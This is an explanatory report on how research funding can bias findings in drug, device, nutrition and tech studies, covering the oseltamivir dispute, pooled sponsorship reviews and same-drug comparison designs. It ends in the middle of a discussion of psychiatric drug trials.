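# Funding bias in drug and tobacco research, and which of its study designs could work for AI safety

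## How funding can change what a study finds

Funding bias is a systematic difference in research findings caused by who paid for the research. Most of the evidence on it comes from medicine and public health, where companies pay for much of the research on their own products. The drug and device industries funded 58% of US biomedical research in 2007, according to *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*. A dispute over the influenza drug oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, illustrates the problem.

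Two teams pooled the randomized trials of oseltamivir and reached different conclusions about whether the drug keeps adults with flu out of the hospital. *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) found that it does, with 0.6% of treated patients hospitalized against 1.7% of those on placebo. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) found no significant effect. Roche paid for the first analysis through an unrestricted grant to a foundation, though Dobson's team stated that neither Roche nor the foundation had any role in the analysis (acknowledgments reproduced by the Oxford research center CEBM, 2015). Britain's public National Institute for Health Research paid for the second, according to that team's longer report, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for influenza*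 (Heneghan, Onakpoya and colleagues, 2016).

Dobson's and Jefferson's teams could each get their answer through a defensible choice of which patients to count. Dobson's team counted hospital admissions only among patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza, while Jefferson's counted them among everyone the trials had randomized, including people whose illness turned out to be something else. An antiviral presumably does little for people without the virus, so leaving them out makes any effect easier to detect. But randomization guarantees a fair comparison only if everyone stays in the analysis. Some of the trials confirmed infection by a rise in antibodies, and the drug may itself dampen that rise, so a treated patient who had flu and ended up in the hospital could be left out of the count. Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues raise this possibility in *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used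 to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (2023). They pooled 15 trials, several of them newer, and found no clear reduction in admissions even among confirmed cases.

The disagreement was also narrower than it sounds. Hurt and Kelly (2016), in *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, point out that the two teams largely agreed on the main outcome, that the drug shortened symptoms by about a day. They also point out that the hospital finding rested on 9 admissions among 1,591 treated patients and 22 among 1,302 on placebo. Both sides had private interests. Jefferson had consulted for Roche in the 1990s, and in 2014 he became an adviser to a legal team acting on Tamiflu, which he declared as a potential financial conflict of interest.

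### Bias, conflict of interest, result and conclusion

In 2009 the Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one (quoted on Columbia University's *Conflict of Interest* page). Primary interests include the integrity of research and the welfare of patients. Secondary interests include money and the desire for professional advancement. A researcher can have a conflict without doing anything wrong, and may still produce sound work. Funding bias, by contrast, is a property of findings, and a body of research can favor its funders even if every author is honest.

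A study's result is what the data show, such as a difference in admissions between two groups. Its conclusion is how the researchers interpret that result, for example that doctors should prescribe the drug. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* (Veroniki, Wong and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 industry-sponsored network meta-analyses, which pool trials of several competing treatments, with 25 others matched on disease, drug and primary outcome. All 25 sponsored analyses reached a favorable conclusion, compared with 20 of the 25 others. In the 18 pairs whose effect sizes could be compared, the sponsored analysis showed the larger effect 11 times, but the differences were not statistically significant. Looking only at results would therefore have revealed much less of a difference here than looking at conclusions. The sample is small, however, and some reviews supplied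 more than one of the matched comparisons.

### Where money can act

Funding can affect research as early as the choice of question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes an analysis by Fabbri and colleagues of projects sponsored by the food industry. Of these projects, 40% dealt with lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health and 10% dealt with highly processed food. Each project may be accurate, and physical inactivity is surely bad for people, but a reader who relies on the whole body of work to understand the causes of obesity will get a skewed picture.

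The choice of comparator, the treatment or placebo that a new drug is tested against, can also change a trial's result. A drug looks better against a placebo than against a good rival, and it also looks better against a rival given at too low a dose. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* describes a study by Rochon and colleagues, who found that most trials with unequal doses gave the study drug at the higher dose.

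How a trial is run can also affect what it finds. In 11 of the oseltamivir trials, according to Jefferson and colleagues, the placebo did not look identical to the drug, so patients or doctors might have guessed who was getting which. Such a guess can change the result because patients themselves report when their symptoms have eased.

Researchers' choices about how to analyze their data can affect what a study finds. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Researchers commonly call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time (a p-value below 0.05). Meta's researchers used a looser threshold of 10% in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being. In joint studies with academics on the 2020 US election, which might have found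 harms, the researchers used a stricter method that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. Leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Trump, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, which the researchers treated as not significant. The correction is good statistical practice, and the complaint is that Meta applied a stricter standard to its possible harms than to its benefits.

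Funders can withhold finished studies or try to block their publication. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* describes how one company tried to block an article showing that its HIV vaccine did no better than placebo. Eight of the 15 oseltamivir trials that Hanula and colleagues pooled came from unpublished Roche reports, and many of the industry trials were disclosed only after a legal challenge.

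Funding may also affect how a study's findings are worded. Researchers call it spin when a text makes a finding look better than the data warrant. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* describes mixed evidence on whether funding drives spin. In wound care, 89% of industry-funded abstracts contained spin, compared with 60% of those with non-profit support, but a much larger pooled analysis by Chiu and colleagues found almost no difference between industry-sponsored and other research.

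### Industrial selection

All of these routes seem to require someone to skew a decision in the funder's favor, though they may do so unconsciously. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* mentions the sense of debt that even small gifts can create. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes another route, called industrial selection, in which a funder backs researchers whose honest methods or views already suit it. This shifts the literature even though no researcher changes their methods or views.

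Their case is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats but turned out to kill patients. In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to test whether patients lived longer, which took years and a lot of money. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the irregular beats went away, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick method. Morganroth's views were the same before and after he took industry money. The funded researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and newcomers learned the method from them. When Roger Winkle, whom the companies had also funded, found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies canceled his contracts.

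To rule out unconscious influence, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which money cannot affect a researcher's judgment. Twenty simulated researchers repeatedly choose between giving no drug, which succeeds 50% of the time, and giving a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher measures success slightly differently, so a few will honestly measure the drug as better. All of them update their beliefs correctly on their own data and their neighbors'. A company funds anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin, and the money buys extra trials. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies a colleague's method, with more productive colleagues more likely to be copied.

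In the model, even modest industry funding made the community less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding made it less likely still. Funding had no such effect when everyone started with the same method, because the company could not favor researchers whose methods suited it. The model shows that selection alone can mislead a field, but it does not measure how often this happens. Holman and Bruner also warn that independent funding can worsen the problem unless it comes with further restrictions, because a public agency that rewards productivity will tend to reward the researchers whom industry has already made productive.

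Industrial selection makes funding bias hard to measure. By 1986, cardiologists without industry money were also using the quick method. A comparison of funded and unfunded studies might then have shown little difference, because industry money had influenced the methods of both groups.

### Reading the numbers

Most such comparisons can be summarized in a table of four counts. Suppose someone collects 100 sponsored studies and 100 others, and 80 of the sponsored studies and 60 of the others favor the product.

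| | Favorable | Not favorable | Share favorable | Odds of favorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored studies | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80 ÷ 20 = 4 |
| Other studies | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 |
| Sponsored ÷ other | | | **1.33** (risk ratio) | **2.67** (odds ratio) |

The risk ratio divides one share by the other, so a sponsored study here is 1.33 times as likely to be favorable. The odds ratio divides the odds, and it is larger for the same 200 studies because odds grow very quickly as a share approaches 100%. The two ratios are close when the outcome is rare. For example, shares of 8% and 6% also give a risk ratio of 1.33, with an odds ratio of 1.36. Favorable findings are common in this field, so the odds ratio usually makes the difference look much larger. *Randomised trials in context* cites figures from Bourgeois and colleagues, who found favorable outcomes in 85% of industry-sponsored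 drug trials and 50% of government-sponsored ones. Those shares give a risk ratio of 1.7 and an odds ratio of 5.7.

Writers often confuse odds ratios with risk ratios. A review of neurosurgery trials reportedly found industry-sponsored ones "23 times more likely" to be favorable. If that were a risk ratio, fewer than one in twenty of the other trials could have favored the treatment, which is hard to believe. It is probably an odds ratio. For comparison, Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reported that a large pooled analysis of drug and device studies found a risk ratio of 1.34 for favorable conclusions.

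Because a risk ratio is estimated from a limited sample, researchers put a confidence interval around it. The method used to calculate a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. For the table above, the interval around the risk ratio runs from about 1.11 to 1.61. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the interval excludes 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation. With the same percentages but only 20 studies in each group, the interval would run from about 0.88 to 2.03, and chance could explain the difference. Hanula and colleagues' interval for oseltamivir and hospital admissions also includes 1. They estimated a risk ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.29, which is compatible with anything from roughly halving the risk to raising it by 29%.

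### Why an association is not yet a bias

Confidence intervals account for chance but not for confounding, which is a difference between funded and unfunded studies, other than the funding, that could explain their different findings. Confounding is a serious problem in the oseltamivir trials. Roche's trials, taken alone, suggested fewer hospital admissions. But they dated from 1998 to 2006, before resistance to the drug had grown, and they confirmed infection by viral culture or antibodies, whereas many of the later trials by other funders used genetic tests that may pick up milder cases.

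Confounding can produce a gap between company-funded and publicly funded results even when every trial is honest and correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 85% of trials against placebo correctly favor the new drug, as do 50% of trials against an established rival. If companies run 80 placebo trials for every 20 against a rival, and public agencies do the reverse, then 78% of company trials and 57% of public ones will be favorable, a risk ratio of 1.37. Companies may also back better products. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* summarizes a 2003 review by Lexchin and colleagues that listed four possible explanations for favorable results in sponsored trials. The first was that companies may choose to fund trials of drugs they already consider superior. The other three were poor research quality, unequal doses and selective publication.

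Some philosophers would drop the concept of industry bias. *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences* (2019) argues that when sponsorship damages research, it does so through mechanisms that can affect any study, such as bad design, so the concept adds nothing. That would be persuasive if a careful reader could find every such flaw in the published text. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) implies that no reader can. It argues that the link between funding and favorable outcomes persists after researchers control for other biases in the methods, and it points to how the question is framed, how the study is actually conducted, and incomplete reporting. But the link would also persist if companies simply picked better drugs. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a design that holds the product and the question fixed,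 or evidence of what the funder did.

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause harm through misuse, accident or behavior their makers did not intend, and how to measure and prevent that harm. Funding could influence its findings because companies that build AI models pay for part of the work and control access to much of what it studies, while other money comes from donors who consider AI a grave danger. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that AI companies have the same incentives to shape research as the tobacco and drug industries had, but their evidence comes mostly from social media, and they do not measure whether AI safety findings differ by funder.

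## Pooling drug and device studies by sponsor

A simple way to look for funding bias is to collect the trials in a field, sort them by who paid, and count how many in each group favor the product. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes this protocol as typical and reports hundreds of studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s. This method works because most trial reports declare their funding, and trials within a field are often similar enough to compare. But each of these studies usually covers one disease, one class of drugs or a few journals, and many are small, so reviewers pool them.

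A pooled review combines papers that each sort trials by sponsor, so its unit of analysis is the paper, not the trial or the patient. The largest pooled review covers 75 papers and, through them, more than 8,000 trials. It uses the papers' own counts, so its results depend on each paper's definitions of company money and a favorable outcome.

### How the pooling works

Lexchin, Bero and colleagues (2003), in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, looked for papers that compared drug-company research with other research and reported numerical results. They searched two medical databases, reference lists and their own files, and asked experts. They found 3,351 titles, read 103 articles in full and kept 30. Three of the four authors extracted the data independently, knowing who had written each paper and what it had found. Fifteen of the papers gave enough detail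 for an odds ratio, and some gave more than one, so the pooled analysis included 18 comparisons.

Lexchin and colleagues used the Mantel-Haenszel method, which calculates an odds ratio within each paper and then takes a weighted average. Adding all the trials into one table instead would mix differences between fields with differences between sponsors. A paper's weight is the number of unfavorable company-funded trials times the number of favorable trials with other funding, divided by the total number of trials in the paper.

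The table below shows the method applied to four of their papers. Davidson, Yaphe and colleagues, and Clifford and colleagues each took trials from five major medical journals, in different years between 1984 and 2000. Cho and colleagues compared symposium articles with articles from the journals that published the symposiums. The ratios and weights were calculated for this report from the counts, leaving out Clifford's 22 trials with mixed funding.

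| Paper | Company-funded, favorable | Other, favorable | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | Weight in pooled odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 39 of 40 | 89 of 112 | 10.1 | 1.23 | 5% |
| Davidson | 33 of 37 | 43 of 70 | 5.2 | 1.45 | 15% |
| Yaphe and colleagues | 181 of 209 | 62 of 96 | 3.5 | 1.34 | 53% |
| Clifford and colleagues | 30 of 44 | 15 of 28 | 1.9 | 1.27 | 27% |
| Pooled | | | 3.7 | 1.32 | 100% |

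Only one of the 40 company-funded trials in Cho's paper was unfavorable. A second would have halved the paper's odds ratio of 10, so the paper gets little weight in the pooled estimate. Across the papers, the odds ratios range from 1.9 to 10.1, but the risk ratios for the same trials range only from 1.23 to 1.45, so the papers agree more closely than their odds ratios suggest.

### What the reviews found

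Two reviews in 2003 reached similar figures. Bekelman, Li and Gross (2003), in *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research*, pooled eight articles covering 1,140 studies. The odds of a pro-industry conclusion were 3.60 times as high with industry sponsorship (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 4.91). Lexchin and colleagues got 4.05 (2.98 to 5.51). Their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent reviews would be, because five of Bekelman's eight articles were also among Lexchin's 30. Seven of Lexchin's 18 comparisons came from economic studies of whether a drug is worth its price, where analysts have more assumptions to choose than in a trial.

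The largest review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), from Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review covers drugs and devices and reports risk ratios.

| Outcome, sponsored against other studies | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable efficacy results | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
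| Favorable harms results | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

Most of the drop from 4.05 in 2003 to 1.34 in the 2017 Cochrane review comes from the switch from odds ratios to risk ratios, rather than from a weaker link between sponsorship and results. The four old papers in the earlier table give an odds ratio of 3.7 and a risk ratio of 1.32, which is almost exactly the Cochrane figure. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that the previous edition of the review, with 48 papers, had a risk ratio of 1.32 for a positive outcome, so the 27 papers added for 2017 made little difference.

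Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The interval for harms, 0.64 to 2.93, allows for a large difference in either direction, although they describe the harms results as similar. Nineteen papers compared the size of treatment effects, which would have been more informative than counting favorable trials, but their findings varied and the papers reported them too differently to pool.

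The 0.83 means that a sponsored study's conclusion was less likely to agree with its own results. For example, if conclusions agreed with results in 90% of other studies (an invented figure), they would agree in about 75% of sponsored ones. Generous wording cannot be the main explanation for the difference in the Cochrane pool, because the gap in results (1.27) is nearly as large as the gap in conclusions (1.34). In the much smaller set of 25 pairs of network meta-analyses that Veroniki and colleagues matched, the difference showed up mainly in the conclusions.

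### What else could produce the gap

Lundh and colleagues also checked whether sponsored studies had weaker methods, using a standard checklist of possible flaws called a risk-of-bias tool. Sponsored and other studies did about equally well on generating the random sequence, concealing it from the people enrolling patients, limiting the loss of patients and avoiding selective reporting of outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding. Lundh's team concluded that there is an industry bias that standard risk-of-bias assessments cannot explain.

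If company trials have no more of these flaws than other trials, the flaws cannot be why company trials come out better. But that does not show that the difference is due to bias, because companies may have picked better drugs.

A company could pick winners by dropping its weaker candidates after early tests, even if it could not predict the result of any single trial. It would not need to choose very accurately. If 50 of every 100 publicly funded trials succeed, a risk ratio of 1.27 requires about 64 successes among 100 company trials. Lexchin and colleagues doubted that companies pick winners, because the evidence they cite suggests researchers cannot predict how a trial will turn out. That conclusion seems premature, since the pooled counts do not measure how good the drugs were and so cannot rule out this kind of selection.

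The choice of comparator is a second possible explanation, because a trial can get perfect marks on the checklist even if its comparator is easy to beat. There is direct evidence for this explanation. One of the papers Lexchin reviewed, by Djulbegovic and colleagues, examined trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Of the industry-sponsored trials, 60% compared a new treatment with placebo or no treatment, against 21% of the publicly sponsored ones. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which the control in most industry-funded trials was a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug.

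Whether to call this bias depends on who chose the comparator and why. Regulators may want a placebo trial, and it is the natural design for a disease with no good treatment. Lexchin and colleagues did not examine whether investigators, regulators or sponsors made the choice. Some choices are hard to excuse, such as when the maker of the antifungal drug fluconazole funded research that compared it with oral amphotericin B, which the body absorbs poorly.

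Unpublished trials could also create a gap. Dickersin and colleagues followed studies at one research center, where 65.0% of those funded by the drug industry were published, compared with 90.5% of those funded by the US National Institutes of Health. If half of all trials in each group were favorable and every unpublished trial was unfavorable, 77% of published company trials would be favorable, against 55% of published public ones, a risk ratio of about 1.4. Selective publication alone would then produce a gap as large as the one Cochrane found. But this assumption is extreme, and Dickersin's team saw no sign that the two groups differed in their tendency to publish significant results.

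The pooled papers also vary in their definitions and quality. Eleven of the papers that Lexchin's team used described trials as industry-funded without defining the term. Others counted a trial as industry-funded even if a company had only supplied the drug. Some were short letters or conference abstracts whose methods nobody could check. Seventeen of the 30 came from reference lists, experts and the reviewers' own files, which could bias the sample toward papers that found a sponsorship effect, since those are more likely to be remembered and cited.

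A pooled average can hide fields where the gap is absent. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgery, and five found a significant association while six did not. Surgery may still have the problem, since a small study can easily miss a risk ratio of 1.3. Among HIV trials monitored by the National Institutes of Health, Ioannidis found no link between statistical significance and whether industry managed the data, though industry managed the data in only 11 of them. Sacristan and colleagues found that in general medical journals, 3 of 6 industry-funded cost-effectiveness studies were positive, about the same share as the 31 of 63 others. In the specialist journal *Pharmacoeconomics*, all 18 industry-funded studies were positive, compared with 4 of the 6 others. These numbers are very small, but they fit the idea that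 editors and overseers can reduce the gap.

People who defend the quality of industry trials have good evidence, and a reader who ignored these trials would often be ignoring the better ones. None of the 13 papers on methods that Lexchin and colleagues reviewed found industry-funded research to be worse, and four of the nine that tested the difference statistically found it to be better. In one of these papers, trials with corporate support averaged 73 out of 100 for quality, against 53 for trials with non-profit support. In another, on the heart condition angina, 71% of industry trials were adequately designed and controlled, compared with 33% of the rest. Large trials are expensive, and companies have the staff and money to run them properly.

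This defense answers the charge of sloppiness, which few critics now make. A quality score measures how well researchers ran a trial, but not whether the trial was worth running or whether the rival drug was any good.

### The most cited trials, and research on meat

Two recent papers counted primary studies directly instead of pooling counts made by others. Neither repeats the Cochrane comparison, though both are easy to mistake for replications of it.

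Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, examined the 600 clinical trials published since 2019 that had been cited most by the end of 2022. Companies alone funded 303 of them and shared the cost with other funders in another 106. The abstract's conclusion favored the sponsor's product in 279 of the 303 (92%) and in 85 of the 106 (80%). Comparing the first group with the second, the odds ratio is 2.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 5.4) and the risk ratio is about 1.15.

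The comparison is between trials funded entirely by companies and trials funded partly by them. There is no group without industry funding, because trials with no industry-sponsored product had no sponsor to favor. If funding bias exists, it presumably affects the second group too, so the comparison would understate it. The sample also consists of famous trials, and a trial often becomes famous because the treatment worked. This raises both percentages and leaves less room for a difference between them.

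COVID-19 is an obvious confounder. It accounts for 24 of the 106 mixed trials but only 24 of the 303 industry-only ones, and industry-funded COVID trials favored the sponsor less often than the others did (79% against 90%). By a rough calculation from Siena's counts, the two groups would be less than 2 percentage points apart if only their share of COVID trials mattered. The actual gap is 12 points. Trials without randomization cannot explain the gap either, because they almost always favored the sponsor and made up a larger share of the mixed group. Differences in drug quality or choice of comparator could still explain it, and Siena and colleagues say their results do not necessarily prove industry bias.

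The figures on openness partly support the defenders. Full protocols were available for 92% of the 303 industry-only trials and 72% of the other 297, and analysis plans for 86% and 62%. But data were already available to others for only 1 of the industry-only trials, compared with 15 of the rest. In 37% of the industry-only trials, all the analysts were from industry. Outsiders can therefore usually find out what a company planned to do, but they can almost never use the trial data to check what it did.

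The gap in nutrition research is far larger. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) covers 500 studies from 2014 to 2023 on eating meat and human health. It counts a study as tied to industry if the study declared meat-industry funding, an author employed by the industry or a related conflict of interest. Conclusions were favorable to meat in 54 of the 78 studies with ties (69%), 28 of the 323 without them (9%) and 23% of the 99 whose ties were unclear. All 16 studies with an industry-affiliated author reached favorable conclusions.

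After adjusting for study design and a quality score, Teimouri and colleagues report an odds ratio of 16.4, with an interval from 7.5 to 35.8, and describe industry studies as 16 times more likely to be favorable. But the shares of favorable studies differ by a factor of eight. Even that figure is hard to compare with Cochrane's 1.34, because the highest possible risk ratio depends on how many independent studies are favorable. If 75% are, as can easily happen with drug trials, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1.33 even if every sponsored study is favorable. If only 9% are, it can exceed 11.

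The raters classified each conclusion before they knew about the study's industry ties, which is a strength, but one person did most of the rating and a second checked 10%. A larger problem is that the industry-tied and independent studies may have asked different questions. A conclusion counted as favorable if it reported a health benefit, increased nutritional value or the absence of an expected harm. A trade association might pay for a study of whether beef is a good source of protein, while a university team follows thousands of people to see whether bacon is associated with bowel cancer. Both studies could be right. The adjustment covered design and quality but not the type of meat or the health outcome, so the figure doesn't separate biased findings from the choice of questions likely to give favorable answers. Teimouri's team call industry ties the "primary driver" of the conclusions,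 which is more than such a model can establish. The choice of questions can still skew a literature, as with the food industry's projects on physical inactivity.

### Whether sponsorship should count as a risk of bias

The standard tools for reviewing drug evidence offer little help in dealing with funding bias. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists the items in Cochrane's old and new checklists, and neither includes funding. The old checklist had an "other bias" category where a reviewer could record a concern about the sponsor, but the new one has no such category. Lisa Bero, who worked on both the 2003 and the 2017 reviews, told Medical Xpress that the key concern was that no standard tool or validated criteria treat industry sponsorship as a risk of bias.

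Part of the disagreement is about what "bias" means. *The risk of bias in observational studies of exposures (ROBINS-E) tool*, a critique of a checklist for studies of exposures such as chemicals, objects to the checklist's narrow definition of bias as an error in an estimate caused by a flaw in method. Under that definition, a reviewer should mark a study down for the flaw and ignore who funded it. According to Teimouri and colleagues, some industry-affiliated authors want quality appraisal to be the only measure for this reason. Using only quality appraisal also avoids penalizing a trial twice, once for leaving out an outcome and again for having the kind of sponsor that might do so.

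Critics reply that the checklists miss too much. A comment by Roseman, reproduced in *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias*, suggests that an item for conflicts of interest could capture routes of industry influence that the existing items do not fully cover. *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, a guide for reviewers who study harmful industries, warns that applying the usual review methods everywhere can lead to misleading conclusions, and gives sponsorship bias as an example. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* recommends that regulators in the United States and Europe add funding and conflicts of interest as a separate item. It cites 2014 advice from the US National Academies that the Environmental Protection Agency should consider funding when it rates studies of chemicals. It adds that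 regulators could include this item without automatically excluding industry studies.

Some reviewers have made their own rules, which differ a good deal. The protocol *Tricyclic antidepressants versus 'active placebo', placebo or no intervention for adults* rates a trial at high risk of "for-profit bias" if a company sponsored any part of it, even by supplying the drug, or if any author has an industry affiliation. *Immunomodulators and immunosuppressants for progressive multiple sclerosis* considers the company's role, rating an industry-funded trial at high risk if the funder took part in managing, analyzing and interpreting the data, helped write the report or approved the final version. It also counts industry employment of the lead authors and statisticians.

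The multiple sclerosis rule seems the better of the two. Cochrane's 1.34 is an average over thousands of trials. Sponsors may have skewed some of them badly and many not at all, so the average is a poor guide to any one trial. Under the antidepressant rule, all 409 of Siena's industry-funded trials would be at high risk. A rule about the funder's role would at least separate trials in which the company controlled the analysis from those in which it only paid. But such a rule depends on what authors disclose. In the meat studies, only 3 of the 63 with industry funding declared that the sponsor had an active role in the design or analysis, and a reviewer can't tell from the published papers whether the sponsors of the other 60 stayed out of it.

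## Comparing studies of the same drug under different sponsors

The pooled counts cannot show whether company-funded trials report better results because of who paid or because companies test better drugs against weaker comparators. A more direct approach is to compare trials that had different funders but tested the same drug, for the same disease, against the same comparator. A difference in results then cannot be due to one company having a better product.

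This approach still cannot detect industrial selection, because once company money has made a method or comparator standard, everyone will use it in their trials. Holding the question constant shows how funding affects a study after someone has chosen the question, but not whether funding influenced that choice.

### Trials inside the same meta-analysis

A meta-analysis pools trials that address roughly the same question, so it often includes both company-funded trials and others. A meta-epidemiological study compares these two groups within each of many meta-analyses and averages the differences. Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials* that this greatly reduces confounding, because the trials within a meta-analysis are fairly similar.

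The usual measure is the ratio of odds ratios. The table below shows how it works for two invented trials of a drug that prevents relapses.

| | Relapses on the drug | Relapses on placebo | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-funded trial | 324 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.72 |
| Publicly funded trial | 348 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Company ÷ public | | | **0.90** (ratio of odds ratios) |

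Relapse is a bad outcome, so a lower odds ratio means a more effective drug. Dividing the company's odds ratio by the public one gives 0.90. A value below 1 means the company-funded trial shows the larger benefit.

In this example, a ratio of 0.90 means that the drug prevents 76 relapses per 1,000 patients in the company's trial and 52 in the public one, so the benefit looks almost 50% larger. A modest ratio of odds ratios can also produce a sizable gap in the share of favorable trials. By a rough calculation, about 67% of trials this large will find a statistically significant benefit if the odds ratio is 0.80, and about 94% will if it is 0.72. That is a risk ratio of 1.4, slightly more than the 1.27 that Cochrane found for favorable efficacy results. The exact figures depend on the size of the trials and on how well the drug works.

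Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled eight meta-epidemiological studies covering 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. They found no clear difference overall, with a ratio of 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06). Studies that sorted trials by whether a company had paid gave a ratio of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), while those that sorted trials by the risk that a commercial funder had influenced the trial gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97). They had planned this split in advance, and chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference between the two groups of studies (p = 0.02).

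This gives some support for judging a trial by what its funder did, as the multiple sclerosis reviewers did, rather than by whether a company paid. But the split compares two small groups of studies that may cover different diseases and treatments, so the confounding that the design removes within each meta-analysis could return in this comparison. Nejstgaard and colleagues call for the finding to be confirmed.

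The COMFIT project (Commercial Funding in Trials) invited researchers who had run meta-epidemiological studies to share their data, and obtained 17 datasets covering 728 meta-analyses and 6,841 trials. Seven of the 17 studies had recorded who funded the trials but had never published an analysis of funding. Including them matters because researchers may be more likely to publish such an analysis when it finds a difference.

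The team then removed overlapping meta-analyses and those that offered no comparison because every trial had the same type of funding. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2022) report in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* that this left 554 meta-analyses with 4,936 trials. They reported a ratio of 0.90 (interval 0.84 to 0.96) from the largest contributing study, which supplied about a fifth of the meta-analyses. They called this figure preliminary and said it was not their primary analysis. A search in October 2026 found no published primary analysis, so the estimate is still provisional. It is probably not independent of the review's estimate, because the review drew on published funding analyses and ten of the COMFIT studies had apparently already published theirs.

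COMFIT is also missing funding data, which matching cannot fix. Companies paid for all or part of 37% of its trials, 28% had only noncommercial funding, and the remaining 35% did not report who paid. If many of those unreported trials had company money, or if they differ from the rest in some other way, an analysis that leaves them out could be wrong in either direction.

*Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* (Bührer, Del Giovane and colleagues, 2023) found no effect of funding in 164 trials of heart drugs. The trials were published in five leading medical journals between 2011 and 2021 and had outcomes such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The ratio of odds ratios for industry funding was 1.01 (0.93 to 1.09), where a value above 1 means larger effects in industry trials. The table above uses the inverse of this ratio, which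 is about 0.99 (0.92 to 1.08).

Only 20 trials (12%) lacked industry funding, although the paper's table of trial characteristics implies 32, so the result depends on a small group of trials. Bührer's team also grouped trials by class of medication rather than by drug, and some trials used a placebo while others used an active treatment as the comparator. A company could still have tested a better drug in the same class or used a different kind of comparator, so the study controls for much less than "meta-epidemiological" suggests.

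The null result still deserves some weight. Bührer and colleagues counted a trial as industry-funded only if a company took part in its design, conduct or analysis, and Nejstgaard's review found exaggerated effects under a similar condition. The findings may differ because doctors have little room for judgment about whether a patient has died. All but three of the trials also had more than 800 patients, and a company would find it hard to hide a trial that large.

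### The same pair of drugs

In psychiatry, by contrast, trials are often small and a doctor or psychologist scores each patient's symptoms on a rating scale. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, used trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics to estimate how a drug's reported efficacy changes when its own manufacturer is involved. Her opening example compares two antidepressants, Effexor, made by Wyeth, and Prozac, made by Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials funded only by Wyeth, but in only one of the three with other funding. Three trials are too few to rule out chance, so Oostrom combined evidence from many such drug pairs.

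She started from the 732 double-blind randomized trials in two large meta-analyses and obtained the original reports for 656. Her main analysis uses the 509 published trials that had the necessary data. These trials have 1,215 arms, or groups of patients who receive the same treatment. She classifies sponsorship by arm rather than by trial, so if Wyeth pays for a trial of Effexor against Prozac, only the Effexor arm counts as sponsored. An arm also counts as sponsored if an author worked for the drug's manufacturer or declared a conflict of interest involving it, though only 7% of arms qualify through such a declaration alone.

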